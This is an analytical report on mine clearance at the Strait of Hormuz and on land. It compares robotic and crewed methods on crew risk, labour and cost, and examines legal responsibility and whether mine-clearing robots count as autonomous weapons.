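The US Navy probably lacked some of its usual equipment. In 2025 it had retired the four Avenger-class minehunters based in Bahrain. Wills (2026) writes in *A Brief History of U.S. Naval Mine Warfare in the Persian Gulf* that the littoral combat ships that replaced them were outside the Gulf when the war began. These ships lack the defences to withstand an Iranian missile attack, so keeping them away reduced the danger to their crews. According to The Jerusalem Post, the three US ships normally assigned to clear mines in the Gulf had been in the Indian and Pacific oceans since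 at least early June.

The absence of specialised ships is well documented, but its effect on the decision to use divers is an inference. Small underwater vehicles do not need such ships, and the teams clearly had some of these vehicles. But the larger neutralisation systems that work from specialised ships or their helicopters would have been harder to bring in.

There are other plausible reasons for using divers in inflatable boats. An inflatable boat is harder to see at night than a warship, and a missile that hits one endangers only a few people. A diver carries little metal and makes little noise, and so is less likely than a ship to set off an influence mine. A diver can also identify an object by touch when the water is too cloudy for a camera. The US ships' mine-clearing equipment had done poorly in tests, which may have made commanders prefer a method they trusted. Neither Cooper's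 statement nor the two summaries of the Financial Times report give any of these as the reason.

Robots may have led the Navy to send divers into more danger at Hormuz. Without uncrewed boats to do the searching, commanders might have judged a clearance under fire too dangerous and waited for a ceasefire. In that case, the robots removed the risk of searching but led to divers working under fire. This is speculation about Hormuz, but the same possibility makes it hard to judge in general whether robots save lives.

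### A force that waited for the fighting to stop

The British-led force's support ship, RFA Lyme Bay, reached the Middle East in June with more than 270 people aboard. *UK Minehunting Force Arrives in Middle East* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the force's autonomous systems are meant to find and destroy mines without putting sailors directly in danger. The ship also brought divers and disposal specialists, who were among more than 100 mine-warfare personnel. The accompanying German force of 140 had its own mine-clearance divers, according to the Royal Navy (2026). Both forces therefore planned for the possibility that people would have to enter the water.

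Operations "will only commence in a permissive environment", according to a joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026). A US-Iranian memorandum seemed to provide one in June, but attacks on ships in July set the plan back, as gCaptain's *Hormuz Strikes Threaten Progress on Europe’s De-mining Mission* (2026) reports. *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz* (Hilotin) reports that the mission had still not begun by 26 October. Three weeks earlier, a French admiral had said that France's minehunting vessels and autonomous systems were "ready to go now".

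HMS Dragon, the destroyer that had escorted Lyme Bay through the Red Sea, was back in Britain by 12 October (Naval Today, *UK's Type 45 destroyer returns home after Middle East mission*, 2026).

Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research organisation, told MPs that Britain had operated experimental uncrewed minehunting equipment in the Gulf for about a year. Forces News' *Gulf left without Royal Navy minehunters*, published on 1 December, reports that he called the conversion of a support ship a "crisis response" rather than a full long-term capability. Neither Savill nor Hilotin credits the British equipment with destroying a mine in the strait.

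Staying outside the minefield protects a mothership's crew from mines but not from missiles. An Avenger-class minehunter put 84 people at risk from both. Lyme Bay has more than three times as many people aboard, although they include medics, marines and soldiers, and one mothership can support several robots. The UK government's *UK to contribute drones, jets and warship to Multinational Mission* announced £115 million for mine-hunting drones and for systems to defend against enemy drones. Those defences are necessary largely because the mine-hunting drones still need people nearby.

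Both crew safety and politics contributed to the delay. The mission's organisers had presented it as strictly defensive, and Iran had threatened a "decisive and immediate response" to any warship in the strait. A completely uncrewed force might have faced the same political objections, though its commanders would have had fewer lives to consider.

### How many mines, and what hit the tankers?

The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, estimated in June that Iran had laid about 80 mines in important shipping lanes. According to Stephen N R's summary of the Financial Times report, the only confirmed sighting was by a Pakistani survey vessel in May. Analysts found no clear evidence in satellite images for some of Iran's claims. If the teams cleared 80 mines in four months, they destroyed about two every three days. If there were only ten, as estimated in March, they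 destroyed fewer than one a week and spent most of their time searching water with no mines in it.

Cooper's claim covered only the established shipping lanes, while President Trump declared that the Navy had removed or detonated all mines in the strait's international waters. On the day Schuler reported Cooper's statement, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes.

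Since then, Iran has repeatedly claimed that tankers on routes it had not authorised were hitting mines:

- **31 August:** The Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from Iran's regular armed forces, said that a supertanker had caught fire after striking two mines.
- **17 October:** The Guards reported two more tankers on fire. MarineLink's *Two Oil Tankers Hit Mines While Crossing Strait of Hormuz* (2026) states this as fact in its headline, but there was no independent confirmation.
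- **21 November:** Iran's navy reported another. That day, a British agency that tracks attacks on shipping said that unidentified projectiles had hit a tanker's stern and, in a second report, a tanker's engine room. gCaptain's *Two Tanker Incidents Reported Near Oman; Vessel Hit Mine East Of Hormuz* (2026) could not establish whether the Iranian and British reports concerned the same ship.
- **1 December:** The Guards claimed five tankers in one day.
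- **3–4 December:** They claimed three more overnight, off Oman's Musandam peninsula. gCaptain's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards Say Three Oil Tankers Hit Naval Mines* (2026) carries the claim, which Reuters could not verify.

Central Command rejected Iranian reports of mine strikes on 28 October and said the main routes remained clear. Hilotin notes in *US military rejects Iranian mine-strike claims, says Hormuz transit lanes remain 'clear'* that the command did not identify the incidents it was disputing. Both governments have a reason to slant their accounts, since Iran wants ships to fear the routes it has not approved and the United States wants ships to use them.

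The independent reports fit projectiles better than mines. Security agencies often attribute attacks in the area to unknown projectiles and report fewer incidents than the Guards do, according to gCaptain's *Iran Says Tanker Catches Fire After Hitting Sea Mine* (2026). The damage can also help identify what hit a ship. The tanker Al Salam II was hit on 25 August and left with a small hole just above the waterline, whereas a mine explodes in the water and would normally damage the hull below the waterline. An inspector who examined the burnt tankers could probably tell what had hit most of them.

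Still, a real mine strike is possible. On 30 August, US forces attacked launchers on Iran's Larak Island that, according to the US military, were about to fire mines into the strait. In September, shipping executives were confident about the southern part of the strait, near Oman, but the latest Iranian claims concern waters on that side. A lane that was clear in August may not be in December, and if Iran has laid more mines, divers may have to go back.

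### A lost vehicle and its data

In late September, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have seized a REMUS 600 survey vehicle in the strait. They said they had intercepted it using electronic warfare and had given it to experts to extract its data. They later called it a Mk 18 Kingfish. Both names could be correct, because the Kingfish is the US Navy's minehunting version of the REMUS 600.

The seizure remains disputed. Stephen N R reports that Central Command denied the loss and said it had "positive control of all of our operational drone assets". The word "operational" might exclude a vehicle that had broken down and that the Navy had abandoned, but nothing published shows that this happened.

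If Iran did take the vehicle, the United States lost a machine where a crewed boat could have had sailors killed or captured. But using a robot probably also let commanders consider places too dangerous for a crew. Some robots may be lost on missions that no crew would have attempted, so counting every lost robot as a life saved would exaggerate the benefit.

The loss could also put other people at risk. A survey vehicle may carry its planned route and the sonar images it has recorded. Iran could use these to learn which areas US forces had searched and which contacts they had found, and could then lay new mines where the search was finished. Encryption would reduce that danger. If a vehicle breaks down but nobody has taken it, the Navy may have to decide whether to send people to recover it.

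### Deminers and bomb-disposal teams

On land, the danger depends on how close a person has to get to the mines. The operator of the WEEVIL plough works kilometres away, beyond the reach of the mines but not of artillery. The operator of the HALO Trust's digger relies on a steel cage for protection. Deminers who uncover suspicious objects by hand are the closest to the danger.

Machines help least with this last activity, because someone usually has to follow them and dig. A flail can make the digging more dangerous if it breaks or tilts a mine but leaves its fuze intact.

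Detectors that better distinguish mines from scrap can protect deminers without a robot. Hand-held detectors that combine metal sensing with radar have saved deminers millions of excavations. Most would have uncovered scrap, but deminers would have had to dig as carefully as they would for a mine. If the radar misclassified a mine as harmless, however, the mine stayed in the ground and endangered whoever used the land next instead of the deminer.

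Bomb-disposal robots keep their operators away from the bomb, but this protection ends when the robot falls or gets stuck. A humanoid robot did so in 14 of its 33 runs at a mock car bomb. In a real incident, a technician might then have to walk up to a bomb that the robot had already disturbed.

A fall in casualties after an army buys robots does not prove that the robots caused it. The enemy may have planted fewer bombs, or the army may have introduced better armour or jammers at the same time. The tasks may also have changed, because armies tend to use robots for the easier ones.

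Suppose a team has 100 callouts a year. Eighty are simple, each with a 1-in-1,000 risk of killing the technician who walks up to the device. The other 20 are difficult, each with a 1-in-100 risk.

| | Simple tasks done by a person | Difficult tasks done by a person | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 80 | 20 | 0.28 |
| Robot does all the simple tasks | 0 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Robot does the simple tasks, and the team accepts ten more difficult ones | 0 | 30 | 0.30 |

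In the second row, the robot has replaced 80% of the approaches on foot but prevented only 29% of the expected deaths. The average risk of death per approach on foot has risen from 0.28% to 1%, so reporting deaths per approach would make the robot look harmful. In the third row, the team is in slightly more danger than before it had a robot. This may still be worthwhile if the extra tasks protect civilians, but it doesn't make the technicians safer.

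Casualty figures by activity are useful only alongside a record of how often people did each activity and how difficult the tasks were. An army could make a fairer comparison by looking at days when the robot was in for repair. If breakdowns are unrelated to the kind of bomb the team will face next, callouts on those days should be about as difficult as on any others. The army would have to leave out days when a difficult task had broken the robot.

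### When someone else finds the mine

If an operator searching by robot misses a mine, the physical danger falls on whoever later enters the area rather than the operator. That may be a ship's crew, a column of soldiers or a farmer. This is true whatever legal duty the clearing force has afterwards.

Wills gives two examples at sea. In 1987, the tanker Bridgeton struck an Iranian mine on the first convoy that the US Navy escorted to protect Kuwaiti tankers in the Gulf. In 1991, mines damaged the US warships Princeton and Tripoli off Kuwait despite sweeping and hunting in the area. The damage shows that ships can still hit mines while a clearance force is at work, but not that a particular search had failed, because Wills does not say whether anyone had already searched the exact places where those mines lay.

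The busier a shipping lane is, the sooner a ship is likely to set off a mine that searchers missed. Suppose one mine remains in a lane two nautical miles wide and explodes under any ship that passes within 50 metres. If ships spread evenly across the lane, each has a 2.7% chance of setting it off. In 2025, about 138 ships a day passed through Hormuz, or 69 in each direction. At that rate, there is about an 85% chance that a ship would set off the mine on the first day. In late August, US forces were helping about nine ships a day in each direction. With only those ships, it would take a week to reach roughly the same chance.

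Cooper said that US forces had helped 1,500 ships through the strait. By the same calculation, if 750 of them had used this lane, the mine in the example would almost certainly have exploded. But if the mine were so deep or so insensitive that only one ship in 1,000 would set it off, there would be a 47% chance that all 750 had passed over it safely. The ships' routes also varied, and some may have sailed before the clearance was complete. Their safe passage is still evidence that the lanes were mostly clear, but merchant crews had to risk hitting a mine to provide it.

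Shipowners insure against some of this uncertainty, but insurance does not make the crew safer. War-risk cover can now cost ten times as much as before the war, or about $10 million for a typical supertanker, according to Financial Times figures cited by Stephen N R. The insurance covers missiles as well as mines, so its price does not measure how dangerous insurers think the mines are.

On land, using a machine can shift danger from deminers to the people who later use the ground, and the injuries can take years to appear. Suppose an area contains 1,000 mines, and half of all missed mines eventually injure someone. Deminers working by hand find 99.6% of the mines, the UN's goal, and have one accident. They miss four mines, which injure two more people. A machine finds 98% with no accidents among its operators, but it misses 20 mines, which injure ten people.

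| | Clearers injured | Later users injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| By machine | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Using the machine would improve the demining organisation's own accident record, because the people later injured by missed mines do not work for it. The machine would have to find at least 99.4% of the mines to do no more harm overall than manual demining. Having deminers search the ground again after the machine could be safer than using either method alone, but it would put them back in the minefield.

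The calculation would be different if clearing by hand left half the area uncleared for another ten years. People might keep using that land and being injured on it, and a faster machine could then prevent more injuries than its missed mines caused. The figures also do not apply to breaching under fire.

Sending a machine through first can protect later users. In the earlier example of a breaching lane with one remaining anti-tank mine, an uncrewed vehicle would take the one-in-four risk of hitting it, and the soldiers could follow in its tracks. At sea, a small uncrewed boat can tow a sweep that imitates a tanker, which the boat could not do by itself. Neither method is reliable against a mine with a counter, because the uncrewed pass may only advance the count, and the mine could still explode under a later crew.

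## How much labour the robots save

Robots can save labour by putting fewer people in danger, needing fewer people in total, or taking fewer hours to clear each square kilometre. One saving does not guarantee the others. An uncrewed boat that keeps 45 sailors out of a minefield reduces the danger but not the labour if the navy needs 60 people on another ship to run the boat.

### Counting the crews

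A British Hunt-class minehunter has a crew of 45, who sail the ship, watch the sonar and destroy the mines. A US Avenger-class ship has a crew of 84, according to the U.S. Navy's *Mine Countermeasures Ships (MCM)*. Ships that work with uncrewed systems usually carry more people than a Hunt, and some carry more than an Avenger.

| Ship | Who is aboard | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt class | One crew for everything | 45 |
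| Avenger class | One crew for everything | 84 |
| Littoral combat ship, original plan | 40 to run the ship, 15 for the mission equipment, 20 for the helicopter | 75 |
| Littoral combat ship, later crew | 74 in a single crew, 24 for the helicopter | 98 |
| Oostende (Belgian) | About 33 to run the ship, up to 30 for the drones | Up to 63 |
| RFA Lyme Bay (British) | About 60 to run the ship, about 100 for mine warfare and diving, and others such as medics, marines and soldiers | More than 270 |

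The US Navy originally wanted to run each littoral combat ship with at most 75 people, when a frigate normally needed 170 (Vande Gaer, 2021, *De modulaire scheepsbemanning*). In trials, the core crew of 40 could not do its basic tasks, or even keep a routine watch, without help from the mission specialists and visiting technicians. The Navy therefore combined the core crew and the specialists into a single crew of 70 (Judstra, 2017, *Littoral Combat Ship Core Crews and Mission Detachments Merge*), which had grown to 74 by the time Vande Gaer wrote.

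With its helicopter team, a littoral combat ship now has 14 more people aboard than an Avenger. But three littoral combat ships replaced four Avengers in the Middle East, so the total aboard fell from 336 to 294. The older force also included large minesweeping helicopters, whose crews are not counted in the 336, and the new ships have other jobs besides mine clearance. The Navy gives each littoral combat ship two crews that take turns, as it already did with its minesweepers, so for both types the total number of sailors is roughly double the number aboard.

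Belgium and the Netherlands are buying 12 ships designed to stay outside the minefield and send drones into it. Army Recognition puts the standard crew of the first, Oostende, at about 33, rising to more than 60 with mission specialists and drone operators. The builder's announcement, Naval Group's *First mooring of the Oostende in Zeebrugge*, lists beds for 63. The equipment the specialists look after includes two uncrewed boats, three AUVs, two towed sonars, two systems for identifying and destroying mines, and two drone aircraft.

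The Dutch navy is replacing six minehunters with six of these ships, so it will not save labour by having fewer ships. The Dutch government told parliament that it expected annual running costs to rise from €37.0 million to €40.4 million from 2032, mainly because the new ships are larger and burn more fuel (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2019). The ships should last 30 years, but the government expected to replace the drones about every ten (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2018).

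Vande Gaer, who commanded a Belgian minehunter, warns against cutting the core crew to a minimum. These sailors have to keep the ship safe while the specialists work, and fighting a fire or flood takes many people. A crew assembled for each mission also needs extra training to learn to work together.

Lyme Bay belongs to the Royal Fleet Auxiliary, which runs the Royal Navy's support ships. According to the Royal Navy's *RFA Lyme Bay arrives in Cyprus ahead of potential Hormuz mission* (2026), about 60 people run the ship and around 100 more specialise in mine warfare and diving. These roughly 160 people could crew three and a half Hunt-class minehunters. They operate around half a dozen uncrewed systems, so the ship might do the work of several minehunters. The number is unknown because the ship has not yet cleared a minefield.

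People ashore also do part of the work. The Royal Navy's *Minehunting teams get ready for global operations and crucial training in UK* (2026) describes three squadrons that operate the equipment, a unit in Faslane that trains their members, and instruction from the manufacturer Thales. The teams also have to learn to set up portable control rooms housed in shipping containers. In Belgium, the drone specialists take courses at the factory, according to Naval News' *First mooring of M940 Oostende in Zeebruges* (2025), and the manufacturer Exail maintains the drones.

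Crewed minehunters also need trainers and dockyards, so a fair comparison with the robots would include everyone who operates or supports either system. The published crew figures do not make that possible.

Some of the extra labour may be temporary. When the Royal Navy tested the towed sonar of its uncrewed boat Ariadne in 2026, it put people aboard as a safety measure. A navy that trusts its boats will eventually stop putting people aboard, but it will still need people to maintain them.

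### The US ships' mine-clearing package

Nobody outside the US Navy can tell whether the 98 people on a littoral combat ship clear more mines than the 84 on an Avenger. The Navy ran no operational tests of the ships with their mine-clearing package in fiscal years 2023, 2024 or 2025. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, could not determine the package's effectiveness because it lacked enough data on two helicopter systems, the neutraliser and a laser that detects mines. The Navy put both into service in fiscal 2016 without the usual operational evaluation, and later supplied only some data from their use in the fleet.

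Other parts of the package have a clearer record. DOT&E judged the uncrewed sweep system "not operationally suitable" in 2022 and had not changed that judgement by its 2025 report. Military Times reports that the system was available only 29% of the time. At that rate, a navy would need three or four systems to have one ready on average. If faults were independent, a ship with two systems would have about an even chance that at least one was ready.

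The Navy dropped the Knifefish underwater vehicle from the package in fiscal 2024, according to DOT&E, which had earlier found that the vehicle needed further development before it would be effective. Each Knifefish system consisted of two vehicles, an operator's console and a station for planning and post-mission analysis. The package now relies on the uncrewed boats and a crewed helicopter.

The boats need more than four hours of maintenance before each mission and an hour and a half after launch to calibrate the GPS and sonar, according to the 2025 briefing that Spendley and Johnston obtained. The ship also has no spare for several essential parts, including the crane that handles the boats and the lift between the mission bay and the hangar, so mine clearance stops if one of them breaks.

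Sailors may not be able to make the repair themselves. Breaking Defense reports that during tests of the sweep system, sailors had inadequate manuals and needed outside experts for some repairs. The crew figures do not include these experts. In wartime, they would have to travel to the ship, or the ship would have to leave the area to meet them.

The Navy did not respond to Military Times before publication, but in June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy had certified that the ships, together with the Navy's other mine-clearing teams, met the requirements for the Middle East. DOT&E assessed the package alone, so the two findings do not directly conflict. The other teams, which include divers and small underwater vehicles, could make up for some of the package's weaknesses.

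Retired officers disagree about the package. Captain Mike Sparks, who commanded an Avenger in the Persian Gulf, told Military Times that he used to be highly critical but now expects the technology to succeed. He recalled that people had doubted his own ship too, and that his crew had used its equipment in Iraqi rivers, which it was not designed for. Captain Sam Howard, another former minesweeper commander, acknowledged that the package keeps people out of the minefield but said it lacks the endurance and effectiveness of crewed ships.

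Both views can be correct. The Navy can immediately put fewer people in danger by keeping them out of the minefield, even if the boats take years to become reliable enough to save labour.

### The person-hours in one survey

The table shows the estimated labour in a single survey, using the earlier example of a contact list with nine mines and 50 rocks. The preparation and calibration times come from the briefing, and all the other figures are assumptions.

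| Step | Hours | People | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance before the mission | 4 (reported) | 4 | 16 |
| Launch and recovery | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Calibration | 1.5 (reported) | 2 | 3 |
| Sonar search | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Post-mission analysis | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Inspecting 59 contacts | 29.5 | 3 | 88.5 |
| **Total** | **47** | | **135.5** |

The search, the most automated step, takes 16 person-hours, only 12% of the work. Replacing the boat with an AUV that nobody has to watch would save at most those hours. Inspecting rocks takes 75 person-hours, more than half of the total. Software that listed half as many rocks for inspection would save 37.5 person-hours, over twice as much as removing all supervision of the search. Faster retraining, as in Project AMMO, saves labour at sea only if the new detector raises fewer false alarms.

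Automation also creates work, because people have to launch and recover the uncrewed boat and then study a long sonar recording. On a minehunter with a sonar in its hull, operators judge contacts as they appear.

The total leaves out the people running the mother ship. If a third of Oostende's core crew of 33 is on watch at any time, the 47 hours add 517 person-hours, bringing it to about 650. A Hunt-class ship with a third of its 45 people on watch would need less labour for the same search and inspections, about 560 person-hours, not counting maintenance of its own equipment.

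But if the mother ship ran two surveys at once, each would account for only half of the core crew's time, and the total per survey would fall to about 390 person-hours, 30% less than on the crewed ship. Most of the saving comes from sharing the ship between robots rather than from removing people from each robot. The number of vehicles an operator can supervise therefore limits the saving.

### When the sonar records nothing

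The briefing reports that the sonar recorded nothing on several missions. If that happened in the example, the crew would lose the 41 person-hours worked up to the end of the search and have to start again.

The shorter missions that crews have adopted in response also take more labour. Two four-hour searches need two rounds of maintenance, launch and calibration, so they take 66 person-hours instead of the 41 needed for a single eight-hour search. Assuming that failures occur at a constant rate per hour and that each one ruins the whole run, shorter missions would save labour only if more than about 38% of the four-hour runs failed. Spendley and Johnston's account of the briefing does not give a failure rate.

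It would be better to have the boat report regularly by radio that its sonar data is reaching the recorder. These reports would take very little of the link's capacity, and the crew could call the boat back within minutes if the recording failed.

### Hours per square kilometre

The number of people matters less if they clear the water much faster. Naval Group says that the Belgian and Dutch ships will clear mines ten times as fast as conventional methods, but does not explain in its announcement how it measured this. In the example, searching ten times as fast would cut the combined time for search and inspection from 37.5 hours to about 30. To clear mines ten times as fast, the ships would also have to inspect contacts ten times as fast, use many vehicles at once, or raise far fewer false alarms.

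A war game by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gives an idea of the scale of a large clearance. According to *Unmanned MCM systems could help clear mines in the Strait of Hormuz* (Dee, 2026), it assumed two possible minefields, each 40 by 100 kilometres, and a sonar that covers a strip 600 metres wide. The plan called for 280 passes of about ten hours each, twice as many as it would take to cover both fields once.

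The force included seven uncrewed boats with towed sonars and 14 underwater vehicles. They would need a combined 2,800 hours of searching, which would take less than six days if all 21 worked without a break. If each pass also needed the five and a half hours of preparation and calibration listed in the Navy briefing, the search would take about nine days.

People would then have to study the recordings. This would take 1,050 hours, or about 130 eight-hour shifts, at the example's rate of three hours of study for every eight hours of searching.

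Inspections could take longer still. Suppose the seabed has 40 harmless mine-like objects per square nautical mile and the software wrongly reports 5% of them. The two fields would then produce about 4,700 false alarms. At half an hour each, inspecting them would take more than 2,300 hours. The plan also included five boats for sweeping or neutralising mines. If all five inspected the false alarms around the clock, they would need 19 days.

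These estimates are consistent with that of Bryan Clark, who presented the war game and concluded that such a force could clear the strait in a few weeks, assuming that Iran would not seriously oppose it. The actual US operation took about four months, under fire and with divers, but it used a different force and searched a different area, so it does not show that the estimate was wrong.

### One hectare of mined land

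On land, machines cover ground much faster than people, but they save less labour when people have to search the same ground afterwards. At the Zimbabwean rate of 25 square metres a day, one hectare (10,000 square metres) takes a deminer 400 working days.

The table compares this with a flail or tiller. Every figure except the Zimbabwean rate is an assumption. A deminer costs $60 a day, including a share of the supervisors and medics. A machine covers 2,500 square metres a day and costs $2,000 a day, including its crew of four, fuel, repairs and a share of the purchase price. Deminers behind it can work twice as fast because it has removed the plants and loosened the soil.

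| Method | Person-days per hectare | Area per person per day | Cost per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 400 | 25 m² | $2.40 |
| Machine alone | 16 | 625 m² | $0.80 |
| Machine, then by hand everywhere | 216 | 46 m² | $2.00 |
| Machine, then by hand on a fifth of the land | 56 | 179 m² | $1.04 |

The machine alone is 25 times as productive per person as manual work. When a full manual search follows, it still saves 46% of the labour but only 17% of the cost.

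Whether the machine is worth paying for depends mainly on how much it speeds up the deminers. In this example, they have to clear at least 37.5 square metres a day behind it, 50% more than without it. They may not reach that rate if the machine scatters metal fragments that set off their detectors.

If breakdowns, rain and transport kept the machine idle on half of its paid days, its cost per square metre would double. Using it with a full manual search would then cost $2.80 per square metre, more than clearing by hand. Machines save more where wages are higher. At $180 a day per deminer, clearing by hand would cost $7.20 per square metre, compared with $4.40 for the machine and a full manual search.

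The last row shows how much a team saves if it can rule out most of the land. For example, if the machine sets off mines in only one corner, national rules may allow the team to search only that corner by hand. The saving then depends on how reliably the machine reveals where the mines are, because nobody will search the rest of the land by hand.

Better detectors can save labour without any machine. The hand-held detectors with radar spared deminers about 31.6 million excavations. At ten minutes each, those excavations would have taken more than five million hours.

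Surveys can save even more labour per hectare when they correctly show that deminers do not need to search a field. Clearing a hectare by hand can take 400 working days. In the Norwegian People's Aid comparison in Ukraine, the team without image-recognition software spent about three person-hours surveying each hectare, and the team with it spent about four.

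## Responsibility for what is destroyed and what is missed

When a mine-clearing robot does harm or leaves a danger behind, the operator's decision is rarely the only one that mattered. People also chose the search tracks, trained the software and set its threshold, and decided that the system was fit for use. How these decisions combine depends on whether a charge destroyed the wrong object, an explosion hurt someone nearby, or a commander declared an area clear while it still held a mine.

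### The wrong object

Blowing up a pipeline, a data cable or a wreck that holds the remains of its crew is much worse than wasting a charge on a rock. Undersea cables have repeaters, thick metal cylinders that boost the signal, and in a blurred sonar image a repeater could be mistaken for a cylindrical mine.

Suppose an operator approves the destruction of a cable repeater that was mistaken for a mine. The developers had trained the software without any images of repeaters. An analyst had accepted the contact in post-mission analysis. The planning staff had loaded a chart that showed the cable 200 metres from its true position, and the command had ruled that a sonar image was enough to identify a mine. The operator made the last decision but could not correct any of the earlier ones.

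The rule on sonar probably matters most. In the earlier example, a crew relying on sonar destroyed about five rocks along with eight mines. Whoever wrote the rule accepted those mistakes in advance, so destroying one rock does not show that the operator was careless. It would be different if the operator had fired even though the display marked a cable at that spot.

### Someone near the explosion

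The safety of a diver or fishing crew near the charge depends on how recently somebody checked the area. If the vehicle takes five minutes to place and fire its charge after the operator approves the target, a boat may come within range during that time.

If the operator could no longer stop the charge when a boat came near, much of the responsibility lies with the designers who put the approval so early and the officials who accepted the design. If the operator could still have stopped it and a lookout had seen the boat in time, that responsibility lies with the people on the ship who did not pass on the warning or act on it.

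On land, the operator of a disposal robot may fire in good faith because of a false report that the street is empty. By setting the size of the cordon, the commander decides how close a bystander can stand to the explosion.

### A mine in a cleared lane

Missed mines are the hardest failures to trace. The table follows 100 mines through five steps, using assumed success rates.

| Step | Who decides | Success rate | Mines missed at this step |
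|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing the sonar within range | Planner, and the commander who sets the time available | 95% | 5 |
| Listing the contact | Developer, and whoever sets the threshold | 90% | 9.5 |
| Reviewing the list | Analyst | 90% | 8.6 |
| Identifying the object | Operator | 95% | 3.8 |
| Destroying it | Operator, maintainers and manufacturer | 95% | 3.7 |

About 31 mines remain, even though each step missed at most a tenth of the mines that reached it, so everyone involved could truthfully report good results.

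If a ship later hits one of these mines, investigators can find the step that failed only if the force has kept its data. A gap in the sonar recording suggests a fault in the planning or the equipment. If the mine is visible in the recording but missing from the contact list, that suggests a fault in the software or its threshold. If it was listed but an analyst rejected it, that suggests a fault in the review. The mine may also have been laid after the search, in which case nobody on the clearing side made a mistake.

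In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel off Albania, and more than 40 sailors died. The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it in early 1945 without finding any mines. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the International Court of Justice concluded that the mines were newly laid, and held Albania responsible because it must have known of them and had not warned the ships. The court also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel after the explosions without Albania's consent. A navy can therefore clear mines competently and still break the law, which matters for robots that work along a disputed coast.

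Announcing that an area is clear is a further human decision. At Hormuz, President Trump's statement was broader than Admiral Cooper's. A captain who relied on Trump's statement and left the established lanes would have entered water that Cooper's did not cover.

### Duties under the law of mines

Hague Convention VIII of 1907, the main treaty on sea mines, puts its duties on the states that lay them. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the layer's control. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. A state that lays anchored mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. If it stops watching them, it must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. After the war, each side must do its utmost to remove its own mines and must tell the other where it laid anchored mines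 off the other's coast.

The convention's wording covers only "automatic contact mines", which include Iran's Maham-1 but not the country's influence mines. Many naval lawyers nevertheless apply the same principles to influence mines. The convention does not make a clearing force liable for a mine it misses.

The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers landmines, including those laid to block beaches and river crossings, but not anti-ship mines. Each party is responsible for all the mines it has used. It must record where they are and, once active hostilities end, clear them or help whoever then controls the ground to clear them.

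Under general international law, a state is responsible for the unlawful acts of its armed forces, including those clearing mines, whichever sailor or soldier carried them out. Individual war crimes usually require intent or something close to it, so honestly mistaking a rock for a mine, or missing a mine despite reasonable care, would not normally be one. The likely consequences are compensation, a safety inquiry, military discipline or a damaged career. Inquiries and disciplinary proceedings are also where an organisation can most easily blame its most junior member.

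Some of the duty falls much earlier, on the people who buy the equipment. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Before a navy can apply this to a mine-clearing robot, it has to decide whether the robot is a weapon. In its 2018 work order, which contains questions but no answers, the Royal Navy asked its contractor whether carrying explosives would make the vehicles "weaponised" and change what they could do autonomously. It also asked whether uncrewed craft would count as weapons or warships, and what liabilities a command would bear while autonomous functions were running.

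### Is a mine-clearing robot an autonomous weapon?

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out American policy. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives a shorter definition of autonomous weapons. At the UN, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has been drafting common language, and its *Rolling text* (2025) shows the draft as of 18 December 2025.

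| | What makes a weapon autonomous | What it leaves out | A robot that finds and destroys mines unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention | Mines, unexploded ordnance, manually guided munitions, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, among others | Autonomous, if the robot counts as a weapon system |
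| ICRC | It selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention | No listed exclusions | Autonomous, but not of a kind the ICRC wants to ban, if it is predictable |
| UN draft | It can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks | Nothing yet, though states may agree exclusions later | Autonomous, even though its target is an object |

The directive's exclusion of mines applies to mines as weapons. An influence mine selects a target by sound or magnetism and explodes with nobody involved, so the definition would otherwise cover it. A robot that destroys mines is not a mine, so the exclusion does not exempt it. The same reasoning applies to the exclusion of unexploded ordnance.

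Other exclusions cover much of the equipment in use. A survey AUV is an unarmed platform, and so is a boat that only tows a sonar. The neutralisers that US helicopters launch are probably manually guided munitions, because an operator steers them by cable. The directive's requirement for realistic testing therefore probably does not apply to these neutralisers, which badly need it, although other Pentagon testing rules do.

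Barracuda, the neutraliser without a cable, is harder to classify. If the navy treats its charge as a demolition tool, the directive does not apply. If Barracuda is a weapon, its category depends on who selects the target. If an operator approves each mine as a target, Barracuda is semi-autonomous, even if it finds its own way and times the explosion.

An operator can also approve a target before launch. The directive accepts this for homing munitions when tactics make them likely to find only the selected target. The earlier calculation for Barracuda showed that this is reasonable to expect on an open seabed, but it may not be beside a wreck.

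Under the directive, operators may select several targets at once if the targets form a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The nine mines on a contact list would probably qualify. The directive excludes general classes and types of target, so a vehicle ordered to target "every Maham-2 in this square" would be selecting its own targets.

If the Navy took the operator out of Barracuda and classed it as a weapon, three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development, and a slightly different group of three before it entered service. They would check, among other things, that its design accounted for risks to anything other than the target, and that it could finish within the time and area its commander intended or, if it couldn't, would stop or ask for instructions.

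The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review, including those that protect uncrewed vessels from material targets, provided an operator can intervene. A navy might argue that a neutraliser clearing the way for its own boats qualifies, but a vehicle out of contact under water could not meet that condition. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which could well include a blocked strait.

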